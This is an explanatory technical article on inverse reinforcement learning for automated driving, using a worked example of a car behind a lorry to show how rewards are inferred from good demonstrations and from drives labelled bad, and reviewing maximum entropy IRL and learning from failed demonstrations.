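# Learning a driving objective from good and bad examples

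## Inferring what a driver wants from good driving alone

An automated vehicle chooses among possible manoeuvres many times a second, so it needs a standard for comparing them. Engineers can write that standard by hand, or they can collect examples of driving, mark them as good or bad or give them scores, and run an algorithm that infers the standard from the examples. The usual starting point is good driving alone, and inferring the standard from it is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns as much as possible of a given reward, which is a numerical measure of success. IRL instead starts with behaviour, usually a competent human driver's, and searches for a reward that would explain it.

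A driving reward is hard to write by hand because the designer has to decide how much each goal matters relative to the others. People mostly agree on the goals themselves. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list a safe following distance, room between the car and the kerb, plenty of room for pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. But a reward also needs a number for how much speed a driver should give up for a little more following distance, and Abbeel and Ng, though competent drivers, did not believe they could specify such numbers with confidence. In practice, engineers adjusted them by hand until they got the behaviour they wanted. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) gives much the same reason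 for using IRL in driving today, where human preferences trade speed against comfort, safety and social norms.

### A car behind a lorry

When a car on a motorway comes up behind a slow lorry, the *state* is the position and speed of each vehicle at one moment. An *action* is what the driver does next, such as braking or steering left, and a *policy* is the rule the driver uses to pick an action in each state. A *trajectory*, or drive, is the sequence of states and actions over one stretch of road, whether someone drove it or a computer only proposed it.

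*Features* are measured properties of a drive. Three are enough here: progress in hundreds of metres, seconds spent too close to another vehicle, and seconds spent outside any lane. The overtaking lane counts as a lane, but the hard shoulder does not. The driver has four options.

| Drive | What the driver does | Progress (hundreds of metres) | Seconds too close | Seconds outside the lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
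| A | Overtakes cleanly | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| B | Waits behind the lorry | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Overtakes and cuts in | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| D | Passes on the shoulder | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The *reward* of a drive is a weighted sum of its features, and the *reward weights* are the multipliers. With a weight of 1 on progress and −1 on each of the other two features, A earns 5 − 1 = 4, B earns 3, C earns 2 and D earns 3. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the order of the drives unchanged, so we can fix the progress weight at 1 as long as it is positive. Each of the other weights then measures how much its feature matters relative to progress. For example, a closeness weight of −1 means that one second too close cancels out the reward for a hundred metres of progress.

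Most of the theory relies on the *feature expectation* of a policy, which is the average total of each feature that the policy accumulates. A driver who overtakes cleanly half the time and waits half the time has a feature expectation of (4, 0.5, 0). Since the reward is a weighted sum of the features, a policy's average reward is the same weighted sum of its feature expectation. Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have equal average rewards, whatever the weights are.

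### Matching the features of a good driver

Abbeel and Ng built their method on that last fact. If a learned policy closely matches the expert's feature expectation, it must do about as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, even though that standard is unknown. This requires only that the standard be a weighted sum of the chosen features, or close to one, and the expert does not have to drive perfectly.

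The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and measures its feature expectation. It then guesses the reward by finding the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is small enough, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it uses ordinary reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the collection, and searches for new weights. Abbeel and Ng proved that the process ends after a bounded number of rounds, and that the number of demonstrations it needs grows only a little faster than the number of features. The result is a set of policies. A designer can inspect them and pick one, or the car can draw one at random at the start of each drive, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectation close to the expert's.

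The experiment used a simulated highway, where the car moved at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. It could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on the left or right. Fifteen features described which of these five positions the car was in and how far away the nearest car in its lane was. One of the authors drove in the simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and the experimenters chose a policy from the results by inspection.

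The learned policy reproduced all five driving styles, including the dangerous ones. The "nice" driver avoided collisions above all and preferred the right lane, while the "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. Two others kept to the right; one swerved off the road to avoid cars, and the other drove off the road and came back to hit them. The last stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. The nasty demonstrator was in collision 11.7% of the time and the learned policy 13.3%; for the nice style, the figures were zero and 0.01%. The learned weights mostly made sense too. Collisions had a weight of −0.077 in the nice style and +0.234 in the nasty one. For the driver who ignored other cars, the collision weight was close to zero, at 0.009, compared with 0.813 for being in the middle lane.

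Two minutes of driving were enough to learn a lot here, but the setting was very simple, with a fixed speed and a feature for almost everything that mattered. The experiment also had no true reward to check the weights against. Abbeel and Ng state explicitly that their guarantee covers the behaviour and not the weights, which may differ from the expert's. This hardly matters for a vehicle that only repeats the demonstrated task, but it matters a good deal if engineers want to use the reward on another road or to understand what the driver cares about.

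### What one good drive leaves open

The lorry example shows how loose the evidence can be. Suppose a trusted driver demonstrates A, and that A is the best of the four by the driver's own lights. With the progress weight at 1, write *c* for the closeness weight and *l* for the lane weight. A then has to score at least as well as each of the others:

- against B, 5 + *c* ≥ 3, so *c* is at least −2;
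- against C, 5 + *c* ≥ 6 + 4*c*, so *c* is at most −1/3;
- against D, 5 + *c* ≥ 6 + 3*l*, so *l* is at most (*c* − 1)/3.

The demonstration shows that the driver's objective penalizes closeness, since a driver indifferent to it would have cut in. The penalty is not prohibitive, since the driver accepted one second of closeness to get past the lorry. The objective also penalizes leaving the lane. But the demonstration still allows the closeness penalty to vary by a factor of six, and it sets no upper limit on the penalty for leaving the lane.

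Two objectives within these bounds, one with closeness −0.5 and lane −0.6 and the other with closeness −1.9 and lane −50, both put A first, but they can disagree in new situations. If traffic thickens and overtaking means two seconds too close instead of one, the first objective still favours overtaking, by 4 to 3, while the second favours waiting, by 3 to 1.2. If the car can avoid debris on the road either by crossing the lane marking for half a second or by stopping and losing two hundred metres of progress, it swerves under the first objective and stops under the second. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) accordingly calls IRL "inherently ill-posed", and *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) stresses that rewards which explain the same behaviour can lead to different behaviour in a new setting.

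More demonstrations help when they show the driver choosing between competing goals. If the same driver waits when overtaking would mean two seconds close to the other car, then 3 ≥ 5 + 2*c*, and the closeness weight must lie between −2 and −1. But demonstrations that stay inside the lane can't set an upper limit on the lane penalty, because that would require the driver to leave the lane for a benefit that outweighs the penalty.

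### The maximum entropy model

A learner still has to settle on some weights. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out how much the matching of features leaves undecided: many policies produce the same feature expectation, and every policy is optimal for a reward whose weights are all zero. Their answer was to model the driver as someone who chooses drives with certain probabilities. Many distributions over drives would reproduce the demonstrated feature expectation. They took the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preference among drives beyond what the match requires. For a drive τ with feature totals *f*(τ) and weights *w*, this gives

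P(τ) = exp(*w* · *f*(τ)) / Z(*w*),

where Z(*w*) is the sum of exp(*w* · *f*) over all the drives the driver could have taken. (The formula is exact when actions have predictable results, and approximate when chance plays a part.) Drives with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a drive's probability by *e*, about 2.7.

Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the demonstrated drives as probable as possible. The gradient, the direction in which to move the weights, is very simple:

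gradient = demonstrated features − expected features,

with the expectation taken over the model's own distribution at the current weights. When the two agree the fit is complete, and the guarantee of Abbeel and Ng then applies, because the feature expectations match.

In the lorry example, weights of (1, −1, −1) give A a probability of 53%, B and D 20% each, and C 7%. The expected closeness is 0.82 seconds and the expected time outside the lane is 0.59 seconds, compared with 1 and 0 seconds in the demonstration, drive A. The gradient is therefore +0.18 for closeness and −0.59 for the lane. The next step slightly reduces the penalty for closeness, because the driver accepted more of it than the model predicted, and increases the penalty for leaving the lane.

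If the steps continue with the progress weight held at 1, the closeness weight settles near −1.02, well inside the range that the inequalities allowed. The lane weight keeps falling, because the demonstrator never left the lane and any finite penalty leaves drive D some probability. Practitioners prevent this by adding to the quantity they optimise a term that penalises large weights, but the resulting lane weight then depends as much on the size of that term as on the driver. The closeness weight also depends on holding progress at 1. That choice was harmless for the inequalities, but in this model the overall size of the weights expresses how consistently the driver picks the best drive, so fixing progress at 1 is now an assumption about the driver.

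Using probabilities lets the model tolerate errors. Real drivers hesitate, misjudge gaps and miss exits, and often no sensible reward makes everything they did optimal. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the model treats such lapses as random mistakes, so it considers an imperfect drive less probable but can still be fitted to it.

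Ziebart and colleagues (2008) tested the idea on route choice, a coarser decision than steering. They collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. On trips held back for testing, the routes most probable under their model shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes the drivers took. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%, and the best rival IRL method gave 77.7%. The gain was modest, but the model also provided probabilities for routes, which the fastest-route prediction could not.

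### From routes to steering

The sum Z(*w*) is hard to compute for a moving car, which can follow infinitely many paths. Ziebart and colleagues could compute it because a road network has a finite number of segments. The usual remedy is to sample some candidate trajectories and sum over those, as the lorry example does with its four. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to real roundabout traffic, using 113 drives by cars on their own and 233 encounters between a merging car and one already in the roundabout. The features were the squared gap between the car's speed and the limit, forward and sideways acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and, for the encounters, two measures of distance to the other car. The method predicted held-out human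 drives more accurately than the two IRL methods it was compared with.

Wu and colleagues included only collision-free paths in the sample of candidates, partly for efficiency and partly because human drivers avoid collisions anyway. The fitted weights therefore explain why a person drove one safe way and not another. They don't directly measure how bad a crash is, because the sample contained none.

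### States that careful drivers avoid

Learning from good driving alone has a second weakness, besides the range of objectives that fit a given choice. Careful drivers rarely get into dangerous states, so their drives contain little evidence about what to do there. Gleave and Toyer note that two rewards may both fit the demonstrations yet lead to different policies, which may differ only in states that no demonstration reached.

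Suppose the lorry example had a fourth feature, the number of collisions, which is zero in all four drives. Every weight on collisions would then fit the demonstration equally well, including a positive weight that rewards them, and the maximum entropy gradient for that weight would be zero. This gap can still cause harm even though the demonstrator avoided collisions, because a planner that maximises the learned reward goes wherever that reward is high, and an error can assign a high reward to a dangerous state.

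Recordings of good driving can also have too few examples of ordinary states. In *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, Morales and Ferreri (2026) fitted a maximum entropy model to 409 minutes of driving by ten pairs of people, who talked as they rode small powered vehicles side by side along office corridors. The drivers were nearly always at cruising speed, but a planner starts from rest and slows for obstacles, and a model fitted without low-speed states does not learn how desirable it is to stand still. Morales and Ferreri therefore drew a quarter of their 900 training samples from moments below 0.6 metres per second. They could do this because the recordings included slow moments, but the same remedy cannot be used for crashes that careful drivers never had.

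### A test on real lane changes

Researchers often did not ask how well a fitted reward reproduces a driver in ordinary traffic. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) checked an IRL driver model against drone recordings of German motorways. Earlier researchers had built the model into a controller to predict how people would respond to an automated car. Siebinga and colleagues extracted all 5,581 single lane changes to the left from 57 recordings, most of them manoeuvres like drive A. They left out lane changes to the right because German law obliges drivers to return to the right and the model had no feature for that. The reward had four features: deviation from the desired speed, position in the lane, closeness to the road edge, and closeness to other vehicles. They fitted a separate set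 of weights to each lane change.

For 2,302 of the lane changes, 41%, the optimisation failed and gave no weights. The speed feature seems to have been the main cause. In 97% of the failures, the optimiser was pulling strongly towards a positive weight on deviation from the desired speed, as if drivers preferred to miss it. This never happened in a random sample of 100 successful fits. The recordings did not include each driver's desired speed, so the researchers had used the highest speed the vehicle reached. A driver stuck behind a lorry for most of a fourteen-second clip would spend most of it well below that maximum, and so could appear to prefer going slowly.

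The 3,279 successful fits also did poorly. For each one, Siebinga and colleagues put a simulated driver with the fitted weights into the scene those weights came from, with perfect knowledge of how the surrounding cars would move. Every human in the data had changed lanes safely, but only 40.2% of the simulated drivers did the same. Another 26.7% collided with another vehicle, 15.0% left the road and 18.1% stayed behind the car in front.

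These figures are stronger evidence against one particular model than against IRL in general. The simulated driver planned only a fifth of a second ahead, too little for a lane change, and the procedure allowed a penalty to turn into a reward. Siebinga and colleagues suggested that fixing the signs of the weights in advance might have prevented many of the failed fits. The study is still a useful warning, because many fits failed even though the features looked reasonable and the conditions were about as favourable as they could be.

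### Current practice

Recent systems still use the maximum entropy formula but rely on it less. Morales and Ferreri fix the sign of each weight, so fitting cannot turn a penalty into a reward. When they fitted the model to nine pairs and tested it on the tenth, the driver's actual movement ranked at 0.90 on average among the candidates, where 1 is the top and 0.5 is chance. The desired speed was again a problem. A speed limiter had capped the vehicles at 1.24 metres per second, the drivers' median speeds suggested a preference of 1.09, and the researchers set the preferred speed to the cap by hand. Several weights in the final planner also differ from the fitted ones, because a fit to single moments misses faults that build up over a whole run, such as spinning in place. Hard rules determine whether the vehicle may move at all, and no weight can override them. In 48 simulated runs, neither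 vehicle touched a wall or an obstacle.

*TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner for public roads, from the company Motional, with a similar division of labour. A tree search proposes up to a hundred candidate trajectories, and a neural network, trained by maximum entropy IRL on 1,360 hours of expert driving, picks the most human-like one. The network's score replaces the weighted sum. An earlier related planner, DriveIRL, combined such a scorer with a cruder candidate generator. It drove comfortably in Las Vegas, but the safety driver had to take over several times. Tomov and colleagues attribute the general problem to the rarity of safety-critical situations in the data, and they rely mainly on the search for safety. In more than 7,000 simulated scenarios and over 500 miles of real driving around Las Vegas, they found that the new planner balanced safety, progress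 and comfort better overall than the planners they compared it with. It controls only the car's speed along its lane, so it can wait behind a lorry but cannot choose to overtake one. The search has its own reward, for which the researchers set the weights themselves, at 10 for collisions and 0.05 for jerk.

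## What it means to label a drive as bad

Careful driving provides little evidence about the states that drivers avoid. Drives labeled as bad can supply some of it, but how much depends on why someone labeled them bad. *Negative demonstrations* are drives given to the algorithm as examples to avoid. They can include a learner's clumsy attempt at parking, a crash staged in a simulator and a smooth pass on the hard shoulder, which support quite different conclusions about the reward.

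### Five reasons for the same label

Sometimes the driver was trying to drive well and failed. Someone who passes the lorry and pulls in a second too early was attempting drive A but produced something closer to drive C. The resulting drive has a low reward, but a similar drive probably has a high one, because the driver was aiming for it.

Other drives are bad on purpose. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, wanted examples of a robot behaving rudely around people. For safety, they made all 59 in a simulator, where they drove the robot into people, followed them or stopped beside them. Hwang, Cheng and Jiang (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning based on Critical State*, used a simulated motorway and let the bad driver either act at random or fail intentionally. None of these drivers were trying to succeed, so there is no reason to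 expect good driving to be close to what they did. Staged failures show which features the person chose to violate, and they cover only the faults that person thought of. Some learners model the bad driver as following an inverted reward, but this doesn't fit a driver who acts at random, because that driver isn't following any reward.

A judge may also watch an ordinary drive and find it below an acceptable standard, which implies that its reward is under some cut-off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human feedback as choices between trajectories, and they take this cut-off from the judge's expectations. They cite evidence that people reward or punish a robot according to how well it does relative to what they expected. A punishment therefore means that the drive was worse than the one the judge had in mind, and the probability of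 a good label is

P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(drive) − r(expected)))),

where *r* is the reward and β measures how consistently the judge applies the standard. The expected drive may never have taken place, and expectations move. A passenger who has watched a planner improve for six months may mark down a drive that would have pleased them at the start.

Drive D is bad in a different way because it breaks a rule. It uses the hard shoulder, and an examiner would fail it however quick and smooth it was. The learner can tell from the label that the drive was not permitted, but not how much progress a driver should give up to stay within the rules. The label is therefore closer to a *constraint* than to a low score. A constraint is a limit that a policy must respect however much reward breaking it would bring.

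The last reason to label a drive as bad is that someone felt obliged to step in. Jeon and colleagues model switching a robot off as a choice between halting it where it is and letting it carry on, which implies that the person thought halting was better than the rest of the planned trajectory. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still models it this way. In a moving car, the alternative to letting it carry on is usually whatever the person does after taking the wheel. In both cases, the intervention is evidence about behavior that the person predicted and prevented. The prediction may have been wrong, and the driving up to that moment may have been faultless.

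### A cut-off behind the lorry

The minimum standard is the easiest of these meanings to turn into arithmetic. In the *threshold model*, a judge labels a drive good if its reward reaches a cut-off and bad if it does not. Suppose that A is still the demonstrated best, and that a judge labels A and B good and C and D bad. Since A scores at least as well as B, both bad drives must score below B, which earns 3. With the progress weight at 1, and *c* and *l* again the closeness and lane weights, this means:

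- for C, 6 + 4*c* < 3, so *c* is below −3/4;
- for D, 6 + 3*l* < 3, so *l* is below −1.

The labels narrow the closeness weight to between −2 and −3/4, whereas the demonstration alone allowed anything up to −1/3. Of the two objectives that differed on thicker traffic and debris on the road, the labels rule out the lenient one (closeness −0.5, lane −0.6) but not the strict one. The lane penalty still has no upper limit.

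Much of the information in the labels comes from the label on B. Without it, the labels establish only that A scores above C and D, which the demonstration had already shown. Labelling B good puts the cut-off at 3 or lower, and C and D must score below the cut-off. A stricter judge, who thinks it a fault to sit behind a lorry, would label B bad, and the four labels would then add nothing to the demonstration. The demonstration is also needed, because the labels don't rank A against B. If we didn't know that A is best, the closeness penalty could be arbitrarily large.

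Real judges are less consistent than this. With weights of (1, −1, −1.5), a cut-off of 2.5 and β = 1, the formula above gives A an 82% chance of a good label, B 62%, C 38% and D 27%. One label on a borderline drive is weak evidence, so a learner should treat the inequalities as tendencies.

### Why a bad drive is not a good one in reverse

A learner that treats a bad drive as a good one with the sign changed, rewarding the features of good drives and penalising those of bad ones, can end up penalising progress. In the lorry example, the two good drives average 4 for progress, 0.5 seconds too close and 0 outside the lane, while the two bad drives average 6, 2 and 1.5. Using the differences as weights gives −2, −1.5 and −1.5. These weights score both good drives (B at −6 and A at −11.5) above both bad ones (D at −16.5 and C at −18), but the car would score highest by staying parked because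 the weight on progress is negative.

The error arises because C and D made excellent progress and were each wrong in only one respect. Shiarlis and colleagues describe the same ambiguity, noting that a failed trajectory may be wrong throughout or in just a single feature. Fixing the sign of the progress weight in advance prevents the absurd result here, but it relies on the designer already knowing the correct sign, which the labels did not establish.

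A label on a whole drive also doesn't show when the fault occurred. Drive C spends four seconds too close to another vehicle. The judge may have objected to all four seconds, or only to the last, when the car cut in. A penalty of 1 for each second and a penalty of 4 for the last second give the same total, so they fit the label equally well. But they would produce different driving. Jeon and colleagues suggest asking a person to pick the fixed-length stretch of a trajectory that has the highest reward. A judge could mark the worst stretch in the same way.

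Hwang and colleagues used statistics to find the important moments. They compared how often each state appeared in good and bad drives, and which actions were taken there, and kept the states where the two kinds of drive clearly differed. But, as they remark, it is hard to demonstrate a bad drive that contains no good states, so a very strict filter can discard states that matter. When the aim was to avoid collisions, the loosest filter led to the fewest time steps in collision. It kept 154 states, compared with the strictest filter's 148.

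There are also many more ways to drive badly than well. A driver behind a lorry has a few sensible options and many poor ones, such as tailgating or stopping dead in the lane. Labelling A as good gives a planner something to do, while labelling D as bad rules out only one of the many poor options. A learner with only bad examples would therefore need a huge number of them to arrive at decent driving by elimination.

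### Attempts that miss on either side

A learner can rule out bad behavior faster when the failed examples were real attempts at the task. Grollman and Billard (2011), in *Donut as I do*, looked for ways a robot could learn from a person's failures while deliberately avoiding the same mistakes. One task was to flip a foam block at the edge of a table so that it stood on end. If the push was too gentle, the block fell back, and if it was too hard, the block toppled over the other way. The other task was to launch a ball from a catapult into a basket. For each task, people guided the robot's arm through two failed attempts.

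The method assumes that the person is attempting the task and tries to correct for failures, as Grollman and Billard explain in *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2011). The movement is then probably right where the attempts agree, and probably wrong in all of them where they differ. The spread of the differing attempts suggests how widely to search. For example, if one push undershoots and another overshoots, a good push probably lies between them.

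An ordinary imitation method would fit bell curves to the speeds people used at each position of the arm and reproduce the average. Grollman and Billard replaced each bell curve with a "donut", which is twice a wide bell curve minus a narrower one with the same centre. This makes the average speed unlikely and speeds on either side of it likely. The hole in the middle is deep and wide where people's attempts varied a lot. Where they agreed, the donut is almost an ordinary bell curve, so the robot copies what people did. After each failure, the robot adds its own attempt to the data and tries again.

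In Grollman and Billard's fuller account, *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2012), the robot stood the block up after an average of 4.2 tries over ten sets of demonstrations, and hit the basket after 6.7 tries over three sets. People needed 5.2 and 3.5 tries. But both tasks used a single joint, and on harder simulated tasks with up to four parameters, the results were erratic. Compared with searching the area around all the attempts, steering away from the known mistakes cut the number of tries from 446 to 135 with one person's failures, but raised it from 13,000 to 274,418 with another's. The best strategy overall was to search near the person's last attempt. They concluded that the robot needed feedback on whether it was improving. The approach did better at table tennis in *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems* by Rai, de Chambrier and Billard (2013), where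 the robot learned faster from people's failures than from a random strategy and became more reliable than any of its teachers.

None of this recovers a reward. Ackerman (2011) noted in *How Robots Can Learn From Your Pathetic Failures* that the robot could not infer the person's overall goal, so an observer had to stop it when it succeeded. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) add in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that someone had to sort the failures by hand into those that overshot the goal and those that undershot it. For driving, the useful idea is that success can lie between honest failures. If one driver pulls in too soon after passing a lorry and another stays out far too long, a good return to the lane lies somewhere between. Staged failures break both assumptions, and a learner that mistook them for honest attempts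 would search for good driving close to a deliberate crash.

### Judging the outcome or the decision

A judge can also label a drive by its outcome or by the driver's decision. Suppose someone overtakes the lorry without checking the mirror. Nine times out of ten the lane is clear, and the drive has the same features as A. The tenth time there is a collision, which lowers the score by a further 30. With weights of (1, −1, −1), a drive without a collision scores 4, but the average score is 4 − 0.1 × 30 = 1, which is less than the 3 for waiting. Someone judging outcomes would label nine of these ten drives good, while someone judging decisions would label all ten bad.

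*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) defines both standards exactly. The *partial return* of a stretch of driving is the sum of its rewards. Its *regret* measures the quality of the decisions and is the sum of the losses from each action. An action's loss is the reward a perfect driver could expect from that state, minus the reward expected from taking the action and driving perfectly afterwards. In the mirror example, the best option was to check and then overtake, worth 4, so the regret is 3 whether or not the driver was lucky.

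The choice of standard also affects how to judge short clips. Knox and colleagues compare a clip that ends before a speeding car hits a brick wall with one in which a car escapes a crash but scrapes the wall. The speeding car has the higher partial return because it hasn't hit anything yet, but the car that scrapes the wall has the lower regret.

Judgements of outcomes can also lack information that more data won't supply. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is above 10. But a perfectly consistent judge of outcomes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, so these rankings can't show which action is right.

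Knox and colleagues asked 50 people to compare short trips by a delivery van on a grid, and collected 1,812 judgements. Regret predicted these judgements better than partial return did, which shows that people considered the situations in which a trip began and ended. But nothing in the task happened by chance, so we can't infer from the result whether people would forgive a good decision that turned out badly.

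Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that the standard people apply can be influenced. People's judgements closely followed a standard when the researchers trained them to use it or showed them the relevant totals. Rewording the question helped only in some settings. People who trained on one task and then judged another followed no single standard, possibly because of fatigue. Anyone collecting labels on drives would therefore benefit from choosing the standard first and training the judges on driving itself.

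Judging drives by the driver's decisions also requires features that reflect those decisions. The drive in which the lucky driver skipped the mirror has the same features as A, so no weights can put one drive above the cut-off and the other below it. The learner would need another feature, such as an estimate of the risk at the moment of pulling out.

### Four hard cases

A careful driver waiting behind a lorry may be hit from behind by another car. The outcome is bad, but the driver made a sound decision and broke no rule. The drive is useful evidence that collisions are bad, but it is misleading evidence about the driver's policy, because a learner that attributes the collision to the driver's choices may learn that waiting is dangerous. It also isn't a failed attempt in Grollman and Billard's sense, since the driver had no mistake to correct.

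Someone speeding to hospital breaks a rule but may still be making the right decision. If the features omit the emergency, a good label makes speeding look acceptable in general, and a bad label implies that no emergency could justify it. Two people labeling this drive could disagree without either being careless, if one applies the traffic code and the other weighs the whole situation.

In a near miss, the decision was poor but the outcome was fine. The label may then depend on who was in the car. The drive is labeled bad if a nervous passenger grabs the wheel, but the same driving may be labeled good if the passenger is asleep.

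Labelling an over-cautious stop as bad, say a stop for a plastic bag in the road, can limit how large the safety penalties grow, which examples of reckless driving cannot do. The label is useful even though the stop may harm nobody and break no rule, and a judge who cares only about safety would pass it. Suppose the car stops behind the lorry and makes no progress, for a reward of 0. A bad label on that drive puts the cut-off above 0. Since A is good, its reward of 5 + *c* must also be above 0, so the closeness weight *c* must be greater than −5, even if nobody has demonstrated that A is best.

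## Learning one reward from good and bad drives together

The inequalities in the lorry example combined a demonstration with four labels, but they were manageable only because there were four drives and two unknown weights. With dozens of features, and drives that contradict one another, a learner needs a procedure that turns good and bad examples into one set of weights. Shiarlis and colleagues published one in 2016, called *inverse reinforcement learning from failure*. It extends the maximum entropy model, in which the probability of a drive grows exponentially with its reward. To their knowledge, it was the first IRL algorithm to learn from successes and failures together.

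### Two sets of weights that add up

The ordinary maximum entropy method finds the most random policy whose feature expectation matches that of the good drives. Shiarlis and colleagues kept that requirement and also aimed to keep the policy's feature expectation far from that of the failed drives. This second aim was hard to formalize, and they rejected two simpler formulations first.

One idea was to require the policy to differ from the failures by a minimum amount on every feature, and to make those minimums as large as possible. But a policy can differ from a tailgater by spending either less or more time too close, so the requirement has to use the absolute difference, which makes it non-linear. Attempts to make it linear again quickly became complicated. The other idea was to add a weighted sum of the differences to the objective and search for the best weights and the best policy together.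 Each search then depends on the other, and the computer has to recompute the policy's feature expectation every time it adjusts the policy, which is slow.

The version they adopted gives the difference from the failures its own variable, *z*. The problem is to find the policy that maximises

entropy + θ · *z* − (λ/2)|θ|²

under two constraints:

- expected features = features of the good drives;
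- expected features − features of the failed drives = *z*.

The term θ · *z* favors policies that differ from the failures, and the last term stops θ from growing without limit. The damping constant λ determines how much weight the failures get, and a large λ gives them little.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to give each constraint a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. Let *u* be the multipliers for matching the successes and *v* the multipliers for the constraint that defines *z*. The solution then takes four steps.

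1. Setting the derivatives for *z* and θ to zero gives θ = *v* and *z* = λ*v*, so both variables drop out.
2. Setting the derivative for the policy to zero gives an ordinary maximum entropy policy with reward weights *u* + *v*. The success weights and the failure weights therefore add up to a single reward.
3. The success weights *u* have the same gradient as before. In each round they move by a small step α times (features of the good drives − expected features).
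4. The failure weights *v* don't need a gradient. Since *z* equals λ*v*, they are (expected features − features of the failed drives) / λ.

If the policy spends less time too close to other cars than the failed drives did, the failure weight on closeness is negative, and the next policy will tend to spend even less time that close.

The success weights change in small steps while the failure weights jump to their new values, so the total can oscillate. To steady it, Shiarlis and colleagues started with a large λ, which makes the algorithm almost ignore the failures. They then multiplied λ by a fixed fraction in each round until it reached a floor, so that the failures gained influence gradually.

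The formula for the failure weights also helps with drives that were wrong in only one respect. As the policy approaches the good drives, the gap between the policy and the failed drives shrinks on any feature where the good and failed drives agree, and the failure weight for that feature shrinks with it. The gap remains on features where they disagree, so the failed drives still affect the learned reward there.

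### One round behind the lorry

Suppose drive A is the success, C and D are the failures, and the starting weights, all of them success weights, are (1, −1.5, −2). The maximum entropy model then gives A a probability of 60%, B 36%, and C and D 2% each. One round with λ = 10 and a step size of α = 0.25 goes as follows.

| | Progress | Too close | Outside the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 1 | −1.5 | −2 |
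| Expected features | 4.31 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Average of the failures C and D | 6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Failure weights | −0.17 | −0.13 | −0.14 |
| Features of the success A | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Change in the success weights | +0.17 | +0.08 | −0.01 |
| New total (rounded) | 1.00 | −1.55 | −2.16 |

The failure update makes both penalties larger, as it should. But it also lowers the weight on progress, just as changing the sign did, because C and D both covered 600 metres while the policy averages only 431. In this example, the success update corrects the mistake by raising that weight, because A made more progress than the policy's average. The two changes to the progress weight cancel out, and both penalties still end up larger than before.

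The correction is sometimes delayed. If B also counts as a success, the good drives average 4 for progress, less than the policy's 4.31. Both updates then lower the progress weight, to about 0.75, and the success update starts to raise it only when the policy has become more cautious than the good drivers.

The example also shows why λ should start high. With λ fixed at 1 and A as the only success, the progress weight falls to −0.52 in the first round and −1.29 in the second, and doesn't become positive again until the fifth. A planner that used the weights from any of the first four rounds would get the highest reward by parking.

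This method requires the policy to match the successes but only encourages it to differ from the failures. All four drives behind the lorry start from the same situation, so once a policy fully matches A, its distance from C and D is fixed. The failures can then affect only how quickly the algorithm reaches that policy. They can change the final policy only if they start in situations that the successes did not cover or have extra features of their own, which the method allows.

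### Experiments with known and unknown rewards

Shiarlis and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated grid, where a robot heads for a target while an obstacle moves around. They wrote one reward for a good demonstrator and another for a bad one, generated demonstrations from both, and scored each learned policy on both rewards. A policy should score high on the good reward and low on the bad one. There were three settings:

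- In the *contrasting* setting, the good demonstrator seeks the target and avoids the obstacle, while the bad one seeks the obstacle.
- In the *overlapping* setting, the bad demonstrator seeks both the obstacle and the target, much as drives C and D combine a fault with excellent progress.
- In the *complementary* setting, the good demonstrator seeks the target and is indifferent to the obstacle, and the bad one seeks only the obstacle.

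Over 20 runs of 60 rounds, learning from both successes and failures gave higher scores on the good reward in all three settings than learning from successes alone. In the overlapping setting, the robot still hurried to the target although the failures discouraged hurrying, because the successes took priority. In the complementary setting, the robot scored lower on the bad reward than the good demonstrations did, because it had learned about the obstacle from the failures. In the contrasting setting, the advantage held when the successes came from 2,000 starting states and the failures from only five.

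Failures helped the learner around the obstacle. Good demonstrators had avoided it, so the reward learned from successes alone was flat there. Adding failures made the reward dip near the obstacle. Some of the measured advantage may be faster learning, though, since the comparison stopped after a fixed number of rounds.

A second simulation, of assembling a two-part object in a factory, gave similar results. The bad demonstrator cared even more than the good one about cleaning and painting the first part, but it cared less about doing so for the second and strongly disliked joining the two.

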